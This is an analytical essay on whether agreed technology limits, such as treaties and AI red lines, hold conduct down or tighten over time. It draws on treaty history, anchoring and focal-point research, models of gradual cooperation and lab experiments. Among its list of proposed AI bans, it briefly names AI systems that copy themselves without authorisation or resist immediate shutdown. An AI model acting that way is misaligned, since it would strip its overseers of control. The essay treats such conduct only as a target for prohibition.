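# Do agreed technology limits hold conduct down or tighten over time?

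## What does it mean for an agreed limit to anchor conduct or to ratchet?

States that fear a technology sometimes agree to limit it, by treaty or by a shared technical standard. The first limit is often weak. It may cover only a few substances or weapons, exempt the uses that governments care most about, or give industry a decade to comply. Some limits then become anchors, meaning that negotiators, legislators and companies settle near the first terms and treat whatever is not restricted as acceptable. Others become ratchets, which their parties tighten step by step and seldom loosen.

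This question has become practical because campaigners want governments to adopt red lines for AI, limits that forbid a behaviour or a use outright. The Global Call for AI Red Lines began in September 2025 during the UN General Assembly, and more than 300 prominent people have signed it. It asks governments for an international agreement, with enforcement, by the end of 2026. The organisers endorse no particular ban and leave the choice to scientists and diplomats, but they give examples. Some would ban people from handing nuclear launch decisions to AI, passing off an AI system as a human, or using AI for social scoring, mass surveillance or weapons that kill without meaningful human control. Others would ban AI systems that help to build weapons of mass destruction, that copy or significantly improve themselves without human authorisation, or that people cannot shut down at once if they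 lose control of them. No such agreement exists. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that on 23 November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, was still asking states to develop a framework for AI risks within a year.

### The dispute over a weak first ban

Critics of weak bans worry that a ban can end up permitting the conduct it leaves out. EDRi's *The future of our fight against biometric mass surveillance* (2024) raises this worry about the European Union's AI Act, which bans some uses of AI. EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, had campaigned for a full ban on mass biometric surveillance in public spaces. The Act restricts live facial recognition but permits it in some circumstances, although no EU country had explicitly allowed it before. EDRi reads these exceptions as creating a permission that the law had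 not previously stated, and fears that the ban could become a blueprint for the surveillance that campaigners wanted it to stop. ARTICLE 19 (2024), a freedom-of-expression organisation, argues more generally that permissive regulation can encourage and legitimise the use it regulates.

A red line can also fix attention on the wrong safeguard. In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused to let its models run fully autonomous weapons, which escalated a dispute with the US Department of Defense. In *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line*, Villar (2026) accepts that such a line may have ethical value but objects to its implication that human approval of each strike is enough protection. Armies already use decision-support systems that sift surveillance data and produce target profiles for an operator to approve. The operator sees a finished recommendation but not the context needed to judge whether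 a particular person is a lawful target, so the approval may be nominal. That approval still lets the system pass as the responsible alternative to "killer robots". Villar argues from law and system design, and does not measure whether armies would use fewer such systems if nobody had drawn the line at full autonomy.

Proponents see the same weak beginnings as something to build on. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, presents red lines as "a crucial minimum baseline" and as groundwork for common standards, incident reporting and emergency planning. In The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), records of real incidents would supply the evidence for refining prohibitions that would otherwise stay static. ARTICLE 19 thinks that even a moratorium or a court ruling against one deployment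 can be a step towards a ban.

In the same article, EDRi attacks the AI Act's loopholes and counts it as a gain that EU lawmakers accepted, against industry opposition, that some AI systems have no place in a democratic society. I don't think these positions contradict each other, because the same law can legitimise a practice this year and provide the precedent for banning it later. Much depends on whether member states copy the exceptions into national law.

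The two camps use the same phrase but differ over what a minimal agreement leads to. The Global Call describes red lines as "the lowest common denominator on which states can agree" and gives this as a reason to think agreement is feasible. Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, uses the phrase for the danger it sees in the UN's consensus process.

Other sceptics expect neither an anchor nor a ratchet. Manheim, writing on the forum LessWrong, supports red lines that have force behind them and thinks the rest will move, like a "do not drink below this line" sign that people shift downwards as the reservoir empties. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, advises states against taking smaller steps first, on the ground that the situation is already out of hand and may not become clearer in time. Even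 a ratchet that works could be too slow. Some of the AI researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) had the opposite fear, that a premature line would hold back beneficial work. One also noted that the more concrete a red line becomes, the further it gets from the abstract risk behind it. This creates a trade-off, since a more precise ban is easier to enforce but covers less.

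### Stringency, scope and participation

An agreed limit can tighten in stringency (how strict it is), scope (how many things, actors or activities it covers) or participation (how many states it binds). For example, cutting a limit from 100 tonnes to 50 raises stringency, adding a second pollutant to the list widens scope, and adding an eleventh member raises participation.

Red lines fit this distinction less neatly, because a red line already forbids everything inside its scope. The World Economic Forum (2025) wants red lines to apply consistently across contexts, geographies and times, which leaves no level to adjust. A change in wording can still make a ban stricter. One of the Global Call's examples concerns AI agents that carry out every stage of a cyberattack against "hardened" critical infrastructure. Removing "hardened" would extend the ban to less capable agents.

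The scope of a limit depends heavily on who draws up the first list. The Global Call's organisers report that the same six domains came up at each of their workshops: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; offensive cyber capabilities; lethal autonomous weapons; mass manipulation; and children's safety. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) points out that mass surveillance is missing from this list, although the campaign names it among its examples. A treaty built on the six domains would have to add surveillance later.

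A gain on one dimension can come with a loss on another. The Council of Europe opened its AI treaty to countries outside Europe, but during the negotiations the EU accepted that the treaty would cover private companies less fully than the EU's own AI Act does, according to The Loop's *What the Council of Europe’s new treaty tells us*. Participation can also shrink while the text stays the same, as it did when Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states left the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty.

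All of these are changes in the rule, and conduct does not always change with it. In ARTICLE 19's survey of American city bans on facial recognition, some cities forbid their departments to use either the technology or information that others obtain with it. Where a ban covers only the city's own purchase and use, officials may still benefit from a search that a third party runs. Exemptions for criminal investigations similarly let use continue, in a setting where errors can lead to arrest. Conduct has also changed without any rule. Several companies stopped selling facial recognition to US police while they waited for Congress to regulate it, which Congress had not done when ARTICLE 19 wrote. A company can drop a voluntary commitment as quickly as it made it.

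The worry about anchoring is largely about conduct that the limit permits. Suppose a new limit allows each factory to release 100 tonnes of a pollutant, and the cleaner factories were releasing 60. If their owners let that increase to 95, pollution rises even though nobody has broken or amended the rule. A study that tracked only the legal text would miss this. It would also miss that conduct hadn't changed when governments tightened a limit to a level every factory had already reached. Such a study leaves out what researchers call depth, which is how far an agreement makes its parties depart from what they would have done without it.

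### How treaty rules change

Imagine a treaty among ten states, A to J. Each may release 100 tonnes of a pollutant a year and releases exactly that, 1,000 tonnes in all. Nine states support a proposal to halve the limit, and J objects. Three of the supporters, G, H and I, have slow parliaments that never vote on treaties.

Under a consensus rule a decision passes only if no party formally objects, so J's objection stops the cut and releases stay at 1,000 tonnes. Consensus is a little easier to reach than unanimity, because the cut would have passed if J had disliked it but not formally objected. The other nine can offer J something weaker, perhaps a limit of 90, or make a separate treaty without J. Talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva in November 2026 produced a weaker text. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia blocked formal treaty negotiations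 among the 128 countries. According to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which relays the Guardian's reporting, more than 100 states had wanted a new law. They settled for a mandate to work out, again by consensus, an instrument that may carry no legal obligations.

If the treaty allows a majority to bind everyone, the vote is nine to one and the limit falls to 50 tonnes for all ten states. Releases drop to 500 tonnes, provided that J complies and does not withdraw. Governments rarely give up that much control in advance, though the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer contains such a power. Majorities are easier to win when the result binds nobody. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that a UN committee approved a draft resolution on AI governance on 25 November 2026 by 79 votes to 57, with 47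 abstentions. Such General Assembly resolutions are recommendations.

An opt-out rule, also known as tacit acceptance, puts the change into effect for every party that does not object by a deadline. J objects and keeps its 100 tonnes. The other nine move to 50, including G, H and I, whose parliaments did nothing, so the total is 550 tonnes. Under some treaties, the change fails for every party if enough of them object. If the threshold were a third, four of these ten states would have to object.

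The traditional route is an amendment that binds only the states that ratify it. The nine supporters adopt the text, but only six ratify it. G, H and I stay at 100 tonnes alongside J, and the total is 700. If the amendment needs eight ratifications to enter into force, it never does, and the total remains 1,000. The total is 700 rather than 550 because G, H and I wanted the cut but took no action, which would have counted as consent under tacit acceptance.

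A framework convention is designed for later change. Villalobos and Maas (2024) describe it in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* as a two-step process in which states first accept underspecified obligations and then fill them in through protocols. J could join the framework without joining the protocol that contains the cut.

When the objector is large, counting parties overstates the effect of all these procedures. If J's allowance were 900 tonnes, as much as the other nine combined, the opt-out rule would cut total releases by 25 per cent instead of the earlier 45 per cent.

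### Why the record is hard to read

First and present terms differ widely from one regime to the next.

| Regime | First terms | Present terms |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol (ozone) | 1987: halve five CFCs by 1999, freeze three halons | Phase-out of nearly 100 ozone-depleting substances; phase-down of HFCs, a group of substitutes |
| EU car exhaust standards | 1992: 0.14 g/km of particulates from new diesel cars | 0.0045 g/km |
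| UN aviation agency's limits on nitrogen oxides from aircraft engines | 1981: first standard | About half the first level for a typical new engine design |
| Stockholm Convention (persistent pollutants) | 2001: 12 chemicals | More than 30 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention schedules | 1993: three lists of chemicals | First additions in 2019, after the Novichok poisonings |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 1972: a ban with no inspectorate | The same ban, still with no inspectorate |
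| US city bans on facial recognition | 2019: San Francisco bars city departments from using it | More cities have bans, but some have reversed theirs, as ARTICLE 19 notes |

Counting the regimes that tightened would settle little, because nobody has a record of what would have happened without the limit. Carmakers, for example, might have fitted some of the same filters anyway. Whether a limit anchored conduct depends on that comparison. A limit may have held back a few governments that would have gone faster alone, even if it tightened five times. If a limit never moved, perhaps no government wanted more and it held nobody back.

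The choice of cases adds a bias. To show that red lines are possible, the Global Call cites agreements including the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, the bans on biological and chemical weapons, the Mine Ban Treaty and the Montreal Protocol. These cases support the claim that rivals can reach agreement, but they are poor evidence about how agreements usually develop, since researchers and campaigners return to the famous successes, and negotiations that collapsed left no treaty to study. ARTICLE 19's evidence similarly leans towards the United States because that is one of the few countries where campaigners have won bans.

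The difficulty of the problem can also affect both how strict a limit is at first and how quickly it tightens. If a cheap substitute exists, states can start with a strict limit and tighten it soon afterwards. If compliance is expensive or a rival might gain from it, they start with a weak limit and keep it weak. Weak initial limits and slow tightening would then occur together even if the initial limit had no influence on later ones.

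Comparisons inside a single regime avoid some of this, because the member states and institutions stay the same while one substance moves up the list and another does not. Failed proposals also help. In Geneva, more than 100 states wanted binding rules on autonomous weapons and did not get them, so a lack of demand cannot explain the failure. No vote took place, and the case does not show whether a treaty without Russia would have changed what armies do.

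## Does a first limit pull later negotiations towards it?

A first limit could hold later ones back in two ways. The first is anchoring, a bias in judgement that leads people who have just seen a number to make estimates and offers too close to it, even when the number is not very informative. The second is by becoming a focal point, an outcome that parties settle on because each expects the others to. This can happen without anyone making a mistake, as when drivers keep to the right because they expect everyone else to.

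Anchoring and focal points would lead to different limits. Suppose states starting afresh would choose a limit of 40 tonnes, but the old treaty set it at 100. Anchored negotiators would move part of the way towards 100 and might settle on 55. Negotiators who needed a focal point would be more likely to stay at 100 or choose another number that stands out, such as 50 or zero. Better information can weaken the anchoring bias, but it doesn't change what each government expects the others to accept, which is what a focal point depends on.

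### Anchoring and first offers

In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects and asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number that came up. The subjects then gave their own estimates. The median estimate was 25 per cent in the group that saw a 10 and 45 per cent in the group that saw a 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

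Later work supports anchoring in general better than it supports this version of it. In *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, Schley and Weingarten pooled 2,601 results and found a gap of about 0.8 standard deviations between people who saw high anchors and people who saw low ones. The effect stayed large after they corrected for publication bias, the tendency of journals to favor positive findings. But it shrank or disappeared when the anchor was a random number or when subjects had an incentive to be accurate. The first exception matters little for treaties, because an existing limit is a number that governments once accepted. The exception for incentives is more serious, since ministries have strong incentives to be accurate.

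Negotiation experiments resemble treaty-making more closely. Galinsky and Mussweiler (2001), in *First offers as anchors*, had pairs of business students negotiate the sale of a pharmaceutical plant and varied whether the buyer or the seller made the first offer. Prices averaged roughly $25 million when the seller went first and $20 million when the buyer did. The advantage of going first faded when the party receiving the offer concentrated on information that weighed against it, such as the opponent's alternatives if the talks failed. Gunia, Swaab and colleagues (2013), in *The remarkable robustness of the first-offer effect*, found that the effect persisted in other cultures, among negotiators of unequal power and in talks over several issues.

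The fullest review, *The power and peril of first offers in negotiations* (Petrowsky, Boecker and colleagues, 2025), comb
ines 374 effects from 90 studies and gives less support to the idea that speaking first is an advantage in itself. People who opened did better by 0.42 standard deviations, but three of the seven checks for publication bias put the corrected figure between −0.13 and 0.10, which is indistinguishable from zero. The size of the opening offer predicted the final price more reliably, with a correlation of 0.62, or at least 0.37 after correction. Some of that correlation may arise because people who open high also bargain harder. When experimenters chose the opening offers, ambitious ones still produced better deals, although the corrected estimates are again much smaller and one could be zero.

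Petrowsky and colleagues repeated the plant sale with 1,052 people playing a buyer who could spend at most $25 million. The seller opened at $21, $26, $31 or $36 million. Higher opening prices drew higher counteroffers and made buyers angrier and more pessimistic about reaching a deal. The seller was a script that refused everything below its opening price, so the later counteroffers partly reflect how people respond to a seller that never lowers its price.

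Opening a treaty negotiation with a bold proposal can lead to deadlock. In *When to Make the First Offer in Negotiations*, published by Harvard's Program on Negotiation, Max Bazerman of Harvard Business School objects that some earlier studies left out failed negotiations, which made bold openings look safer than they were. Researchers who analysed more than 26 million eBay negotiations found that lower offers from buyers brought prices down, but overly ambitious ones risked losing the sale. A campaigner who opens with a strict ban may therefore get a stricter treaty or no treaty. A modest opening can also backfire. *When your anchor sinks your boat* examines bargainers who lose by going first because they know less than the other side. A seller who underestimates what the buyer would pay, for example, can name a price below what the buyer was about to offer. Governments that propose a weak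 limit out of caution could likewise ask for less than others were ready to accept.

### When the anchor is a legal limit

A cap on damages resembles a treaty limit more closely than an asking price does. Orr and Guthrie (2006), in *Anchoring, Information, Expertise, and Negotiation*, describe an experiment on such caps by Jennifer Robbennolt and Christina Studebaker. They gave mock jurors a case about a patient who contracted HIV from a blood transfusion, and told different groups about different legal caps on punitive damages, the part of an award meant to punish. No cap applied to compensatory damages, which cover the patient's losses.

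| Cap on punitive damages | Average punitive award | Average compensatory award |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $83,100 | $1.4 million |
| $5 million | $3.0 million | $2.1 million |
| $50 million | $15 million | $7.6 million |
| No cap | $5.0 million | $5.4 million |

Jurors with a $50 million cap on punitive damages awarded three times as much in punitive damages as jurors with no cap. Critics of weak bans fear the same effect, that a generous limit will draw conduct up towards it. The cap also affected compensatory awards, which it did not cover. Jurors under the tightest cap awarded less in compensatory damages, rather than awarding more to make up for the limit on punitive damages.

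Mock jurors, though, have little idea what an injury is worth, and nobody pays the awards they set. Anchors moved insurance professionals less. Jeffrey Rachlinski and Guthrie asked insurance professionals the most they would pay to settle a car-accident claim. Raising the policy limit from $150,000 to $500,000 increased the average answer from about $51,000 to $79,000, but the median only from $50,000 to $60,000. In another of their experiments with insurers, the anchor had no significant effect.

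### What happens when an obligation changes

Anchoring experiments usually present only one number. In *Obligations and Cooperative Behaviour in Public Good Games* (2008), Roberto Galbiati and Pietro Vertova studied a stated minimum that later changed. In a public goods game, each player decides how much money to put into a common pot, which the experimenter enlarges and shares out equally. Each player earns the most by keeping their money, even though the group earns the most if everyone gives. Galbiati and Vertova announced a minimum contribution and held the financial reward for each extra unit contributed constant, so a higher minimum changed what players were supposed to give without making giving more profitable.

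Groups with a higher minimum contributed more. When the experimenters unexpectedly raised the minimum, contributions recovered for a while. When they lowered it, contributions kept declining at much the same rate as before. The response to the higher minimum is mildly encouraging for anyone hoping to tighten a weak rule, because it came from players used to a low one. But a stated obligation could not sustain cooperation over time by itself.

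Armin Falk, Ernst Fehr and Christian Zehnder found a more durable effect in *Fairness Perceptions and Reservation Wages* (2006). Some of their subjects played firms and offered wages, while others played workers and stated the lowest wage they would accept. Introducing a minimum wage raised the lowest wage workers would accept, often above the minimum itself. After the experimenters abolished the minimum, workers still demanded more than they had before it was introduced, and firms had to keep paying more. Workers had apparently come to see any offer below the old minimum as unfair.

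A treaty limit might similarly go on restraining governments after its repeal, if their publics have come to regard it as the least they are owed. But people could also come to see whatever a lax limit allows as fair. The workers in the experiment who felt entitled to the old minimum could also refuse a bad offer, whereas the people whom a weak treaty fails to protect often have no power to refuse.

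### Why a conspicuous line is easier to hold

The economist Thomas Schelling set out the theory of focal points in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if the two could not communicate. A majority chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Each is the answer that people expect others to think of, though neither is better in itself than the alternatives.

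Schelling argued that bargainers who can talk face much the same problem. Many possible deals would suit both sides better than none, and each side concedes only as far as it expects it must. Someone who retreats from demanding 60 per cent to 50 can plausibly stop there, but if they retreat to 49, the other side sees no reason for them to stop and keeps pushing. Schelling applied the same reasoning to poison gas, which Germany and the Western Allies did not use against each other on the battlefield in the Second World War, although Japan used it against Chinese forces. Enemies can recognise a rule of "no gas" without negotiating, whereas a rule permitting some gas would have required them to work out how much, against whom and in what circumstances while fighting each other.

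If this is right, a limit should be hard to move by small amounts in either direction. Suppose the limit is 100 tonnes and a government proposes 93. Opponents can ask what is special about 93, and they have reason to expect a proposal of 85 next year. A halving or a complete ban requires governments to give up more, but it gives everyone a place to stop. Limits that work as focal points should therefore stay the same for long periods and then change in large steps.

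The argument favours outright bans, which are hard to erode gradually because any use at all is visibly a breach. But once a state has openly broken a ban, there may be no obvious second limit to fall back on. Much also depends on whether governments can tell where the limit lies. The word "hardened" in the Global Call's cyberattack example makes this unclear, since states could argue indefinitely about which systems count. The wider ban, without that word, might be easier to defend.

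Schelling supported the argument with informal questions and historical examples. It can look too convenient, because almost any line that lasted can be called conspicuous in hindsight. The argument is useful when analysts name the conspicuous alternatives before the parties meet.

### Traces in real treaties

Limits on nuclear tests fit the expected pattern fairly well. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 capped American and Soviet underground weapons tests at 150 kilotons. Two years later the two governments applied the same limit to individual peaceful explosions. The next agreed limit was zero, in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. During the talks, the nuclear powers first disagreed over how small permitted explosions would have to be, then accepted a ban on all explosions. That treaty has never entered into force, and the end of the Cold War had changed what the governments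 wanted, so focal points explain at most part of the move to zero.

Baselines can last longer than the targets built on them. The UN climate convention of 1992 referred to emissions in 1990, the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 measured most cuts from that year, and the European Union still does. The United States measured its pledge under the Paris Agreement from 2005 instead. Both choices were convenient, because European emissions fell soon after 1990 as industry in the former communist countries collapsed, and American emissions were near their peak in 2005. A baseline that everyone had kept despite the inconvenience would be better evidence of a pull. Round numbers do not always last either, as countries later replaced the ozone treaty's first target of a 50 per cent cut.

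The most systematic evidence is about treaty wording. Todd Allee and Manfred Elsig compared several hundred trade agreements in *Are the Contents of International Treaties Copied and Pasted?* (2019). Most of the agreements copied a sizeable majority of their text word for word from an earlier one, and at least 100 copied 80 per cent or more from a single earlier agreement. Copying was most common among governments with few negotiators and among powerful states that wanted to spread their own rules.

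This makes it likely that later AI treaties, including those between other states, would reuse the first one's definitions and exceptions. It is less evidence that they would be equally weak, because negotiators can copy 95 per cent of a text and still change the number that sets the limit. Nor is a bias needed to explain why the two groups that copied most did so, since one wanted to save effort and the other wanted to get its way.

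### From students to governments

Of the 374 effects that Petrowsky and colleagues pooled, 366 came from laboratories, classrooms or written scenarios, and 357 came from people who negotiated only once. Governments use specialists and bargain for years over many issues at once. The experiments give some indication of how much each difference matters.

Expertise appears to weaken the effect of an anchor without removing it. Orr and Guthrie found an average correlation of 0.50 between an anchor and the outcome of a negotiation, and 0.37 among experienced negotiators, though few studies covered that group. Mussweiler, Englich and Strack describe an experiment with judges in *Anchoring effect*. Judges who considered a demand for 34 months in prison gave sentences almost eight months longer than those who considered a demand for 12 months, although they knew that the demand came from a computer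 science student playing the prosecutor.

Information has a similar modest effect. The correlation was 0.38 when negotiators knew something about the other side's position and 0.54 when they knew little. Complexity also seems to matter. In the review by Petrowsky and colleagues, first offers had an effect of 1.17 standard deviations in talks over a single issue and 0.71 in talks over three or more. Treaty delegations have experts, information and a long agenda, so anchoring should be weaker among them than in a classroom, though probably not absent.

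Focal points should carry over from experiments to treaty talks better than errors of judgement do. A hundred governments that must all accept the same sentence have a harder coordination problem than two students negotiating over a factory, and every delegation already knows the existing limit. The consensus rule strengthens the pull of that limit, because it stays in force whenever the talks fail. If first limits do hold back later ones, expectations and procedure are more likely causes than faulty judgement.

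### Telling a pull from unchanged interests

A limit may stay the same simply because no government wants a stricter one, so the informative cases are those in which governments' interests changed. Suppose two pollutants do equal harm and cost the same to replace, but negotiators limited one to 100 tonnes and the other to 60 for an accidental reason, such as the year in which each was discussed. A cheap substitute for both then appears. If both limits fall to 20 tonnes, the first limits had no lasting effect. If they fall to 40 and 25, the first round of negotiations still influenced the later one.

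If a first limit does pull later ones towards it, the cause might still not be anchoring. Companies may have built factories to meet the first limit and now lobby to protect them, in which case the limit has changed their interests rather than officials' judgement. Private records from before the talks would help to distinguish these explanations. If officials' own estimates of the best limit lean towards the old number before they have considered what other states or their own industries will accept, that points to anchoring. If they estimate that 20 is best but their delegation proposes 50 because it expects other states to stop there, the old limit is affecting the proposal through expectations about those states.

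## Can states start with a weak agreement and deepen it later?

Governments sometimes accept a weak first limit because they expect to strengthen it. Something has to change before they will, since a government that wanted only a 10 per cent cut in the first year will otherwise want the same cut in the tenth. It may come to trust the other members, or find that compliance is cheaper than it feared. Its industries may also adjust, making a stricter limit less costly for them.

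### Reasons to start small

A government unsure whether others will keep their promises risks less by promising a little. For this reason, Schelling recommended dividing a large bargain into a series of small ones. Neither side gains much by cheating on any one, and a side that cheats puts all the later ones at risk.

A small start also gives governments time to learn. In 1979 European and North American states signed a framework convention on cross-border air pollution. It set no emission limits but supported a shared monitoring programme. A 1985 protocol required each party to cut sulphur emissions by 30 per cent. By 1994 the parties knew enough about how much acid different soils and lakes could absorb to replace the flat percentage with a separate target for each country. The ozone treaty, the usual example of gradual tightening, also grew out of a framework convention.

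Some agreements are easier to reach in stages. The United States banned its companies from bribing foreign officials in 1977, but for years it failed to persuade other governments to pass similar laws. Members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, eventually agreed in 1994 on a non-binding recommendation, in 1996 on ending tax deductions for bribes, and in 1997 on a convention that makes such bribery a crime. The political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal credit this sequence with succeeding where earlier efforts failed.

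Domestic reforms give states a less obvious reason to deepen an agreement slowly. Urpelainen (2011), in *Domestic reform as a rationale for gradualism in international cooperation*, uses a model to explain why states hold back on reforms such as retraining miners or rebuilding power stations, even though these make later cooperation easier. Suppose nine of ten states rebuild their factories to run without a pollutant and the tenth does not. The nine can threaten to start polluting again, but the tenth knows they would now save little by doing so. States that foresee this problem reform only part of the way. In the model, they go further and faster when there are fewer of them, or when they have more collective power to punish a defector.

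Trade economists have described a more helpful effect of adjustment. Governments have cut tariffs over decades of negotiating rounds, even though a government can restore a tariff at any time. In a model by Robert Staiger, an early cut moves workers out of the protected industry, and some lose the skills that made them productive there. The government then has less to gain from restoring the tariff. Adjustment can therefore reduce a state's temptation to cheat, but it can also weaken the state's threats against others that have not adjusted.

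### What easy compliance proves

Supporters of gradual agreements often point out that states keep most of their treaty promises. The legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in *On Compliance* (1993) that breaches usually come from unclear rules or a lack of capacity, and that punishment does little to make states comply. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom objected in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996) that states may comply because their treaties require so little. If ten states were going to cut a pollutant by 10 per cent anyway, a treaty that requires 10 per cent will have perfect compliance and need no enforcement. That record could not be used to predict what the same states would do under a requirement of 50 per cent, when each would save a lot of money by cheating.

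Evan Ringquist and Tatiana Kostadinova (2005) found that the countries that ratified the 1985 sulphur protocol made large cuts, but that the protocol itself had no discernible effect on their emissions. It attracted countries that were already cutting.

A treaty that changes nothing at first could still help countries reach one that does, and the same group of countries did agree on more demanding sulphur targets nine years later. The objection matters more for how negotiators should deepen a treaty. If the temptation to cheat grows with each tightening, enforcement has to get stronger too. Members who tighten the limits but not the penalties, because compliance has been good for years, may find that it was good because the terms were easy.

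### A model of cooperation that can only rise

Some forms of cooperation are hard to reverse. A state that has destroyed its missiles or scrapped its fishing fleet cannot cheaply rebuild them. In *Gradualism and Irreversibility*, Lockwood and Thomas (2002) worked out how much cooperation two self-interested players can reach when each can raise its level of cooperation but never lower it.

In every period both players choose a level at the same time. Take the case in which each player's payoff for the period is

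b × (other's level) − (own level)² / 2

so a player benefits from the other's cooperation and pays for its own, at a cost that climbs faster as the level rises. Let b be 1. If the two players move together, one more unit brings each of them a benefit of 1 and a cost equal to their current level, so the level that is best for both is 1. Each would then earn 0.5 per period.

They cannot go straight to 1, because once both had reached it, neither could offer or withhold any further cooperation. Each would therefore prefer to stay at zero while the other moved, which would earn it 1 per period instead of 0.5. In an ordinary repeated game, a patient player could deter this by threatening to return to zero as well. Here, if one player stops raising its cooperation, the other's harshest possible response is to stop too.

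A player therefore takes each step only for the sake of the other's next step. Write c(t) for the level in period t, and δ for the discount factor, the value today of receiving one unit next period. Moving from c(t−1) to c(t) costs a player [c(t)² − c(t−1)²] / 2 in every period from then on. In return, the other player's next rise brings b[c(t+1) − c(t)] in every period, starting one period later and therefore worth δ times as much. On the best path that the players can sustain, the cost and the reward are equal:

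δb[c(t+1) − c(t)] = [c(t)² − c(t−1)²] / 2

Adding these equations up from the start gives c(t+1) = c(1) + c(t)² / (2δb). If the first step is larger than δb/2, the levels that follow grow without limit, which no player would find credible. The best path therefore starts at δb/2 and continues as

c(t+1) = δb/2 + c(t)² / (2δb)

With a discount factor of 0.9, the first four levels are 0.45, 0.56, 0.63 and 0.67. The levels reach 0.77 by the tenth period and 0.83 by the twentieth, and they approach 0.9 but never reach it. At the first step, rising from zero to 0.45 lowers a player's own payoff by 0.45²/2, or about 0.10 per period. This is balanced by the other player's next rise, which is worth 0.9 × 0.1125, also about 0.10. With a discount factor of 0.8, the formula gives a first level of 0.4 and a limit of 0.8, the values Lockwood and Thomas report for this payoff.

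Cooperation stops rising before it reaches 1 because the players run out of future cooperation to withhold. Suppose both had reached 0.95 and one considered going to 0.96. That would lower its payoff by about 0.0096 per period, so the other's next increase would have to be at least 0.0106 to make up for the loss and the delay. Each later increase would have to be bigger still, which would soon take both players past the point where cooperation is worthwhile, so neither would expect the other to keep going. Below 0.9, each step can be smaller than the one before and still be worth taking.

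These players lose very little by stopping at 0.9, where they earn 0.495 per period. Most of their loss comes from the slow climb to that level. Each player's discounted payoff over the whole path is 90 per cent of what immediate full cooperation would have brought. Less patient players do much worse. With a discount factor of 0.5, they start at 0.25, never pass 0.5, and get half of the full-cooperation payoff. Shorter periods have the same effect as greater patience, because each player waits less for the other's response. This gives governments a reason to take small steps often.

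The result depends on how the benefits change as contributions grow. Lockwood and Thomas also consider a joint project in which every unit brings the same benefit and has the same cost until the project is complete. Sufficiently patient players then get as close to completion as they like, while impatient ones contribute nothing. In that case, a weak start doesn't mean the players will stop partway.

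Lockwood and Thomas also found that players can sustain more cooperation if they are able to take back a small part of it. A player that cheats can then cut its cooperation a little further, but the other can punish it more severely, and for small amounts of backsliding the second effect is larger. A treaty that forbids its members to loosen a limit protects the progress already made, but it also removes a threat that might have persuaded a reluctant member to keep up.

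The model suits scrapped missiles better than laws, because a parliament can repeal a law. It also assumes that the players have identical interests and that each sees everything the other does, so its reasoning is more useful than its numbers.

### Rising stakes in the laboratory

Experiments support gradual steps most clearly when nobody can gain by cheating while the rest of the group cooperates. In *One Step at a Time*, Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2020) put 256 people, mostly students in Beijing, into groups of four. In each of 12 periods, every player received 20 points and chose whether to contribute a set stake. If all four contributed, each got back double the stake. If anyone refused, those who had contributed lost their stake.

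Some groups played for 14 points throughout. Others played for 2 points in the first six periods and 14 after that. In the gradual version, the stake rose by 2 points a period until it reached 12, then went to 14 for the second half. In the last period, all four members contributed in 61.1 per cent of the gradual groups, 33.3 per cent of the groups with the sudden jump, and 16.7 per cent of the groups with high stakes throughout. With only 18 groups in each version, the gradual groups' advantage over those with the sudden jump was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06), but their advantage over those that started high was clearly significant.

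The groups that jumped resemble the states in Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's objection. About 70 per cent of them cooperated successfully at a stake of 2 points, as good a record as the gradual groups had. When the stake rose to 14, their success rate fell by more than half, even though the share of individuals who contributed fell by only about 15 percentage points. One refusal was enough to make a group fail, and groups that had failed once rarely recovered. Keeping a very weak agreement for a long time may therefore prepare states poorly for a strong one without intermediate steps.

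The trust people built did not last long in new groups. When the experimenters reshuffled everyone, 86 per cent of those from the gradual version paid in the first period, compared with 74 per cent of the rest. The difference disappeared almost at once, after the new groups disappointed them.

Starting small is less reliable for the many treaties under which a state can gain by letting the others cut while it does not. James Andreoni and Larry Samuelson (2006) had people play a prisoner's dilemma twice. In this game, each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does. Putting the smaller stakes first worked best, but cooperation was still low in the second round, when the stakes were larger.

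A rule that contributions may never fall can make people more cautious at the start. Gallier, Ockenfels and Sturm (2024), in *More frequent commitments promote cooperation, ratcheting does not*, tested such a rule in a public goods game with 368 people in groups of four. Each player had 100 units per round, and every unit contributed paid half a unit to each member of the group. The experiment imitated the Paris Agreement on climate change, under which each new national pledge is supposed to go further than the last.

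| Average contribution per round, out of 100 | First round | Last round | All five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One decision, free to go down | 46.4 | 11.1 | 31.5 |
| One decision, never down | 20.9 | 35.6 | 28.7 |
| Five smaller decisions, free to go down | 67.8 | 52.1 | 59.5 |
| Five smaller decisions, never down | 47.1 | 68.1 | 58.4 |

People who could never reduce their contributions began with less than half as much as people who could when each round had one decision, and about 70 per cent as much when it had five. Gallier and Sturm (2021) had already found the same caution in *The Ratchet Effect in Social Dilemmas*. They named it after the ratchet effect in economics, where people hold back today because a good performance would raise tomorrow's target. Participants expected a high contribution to become their own minimum, which they would have to keep giving even if others gave nothing.

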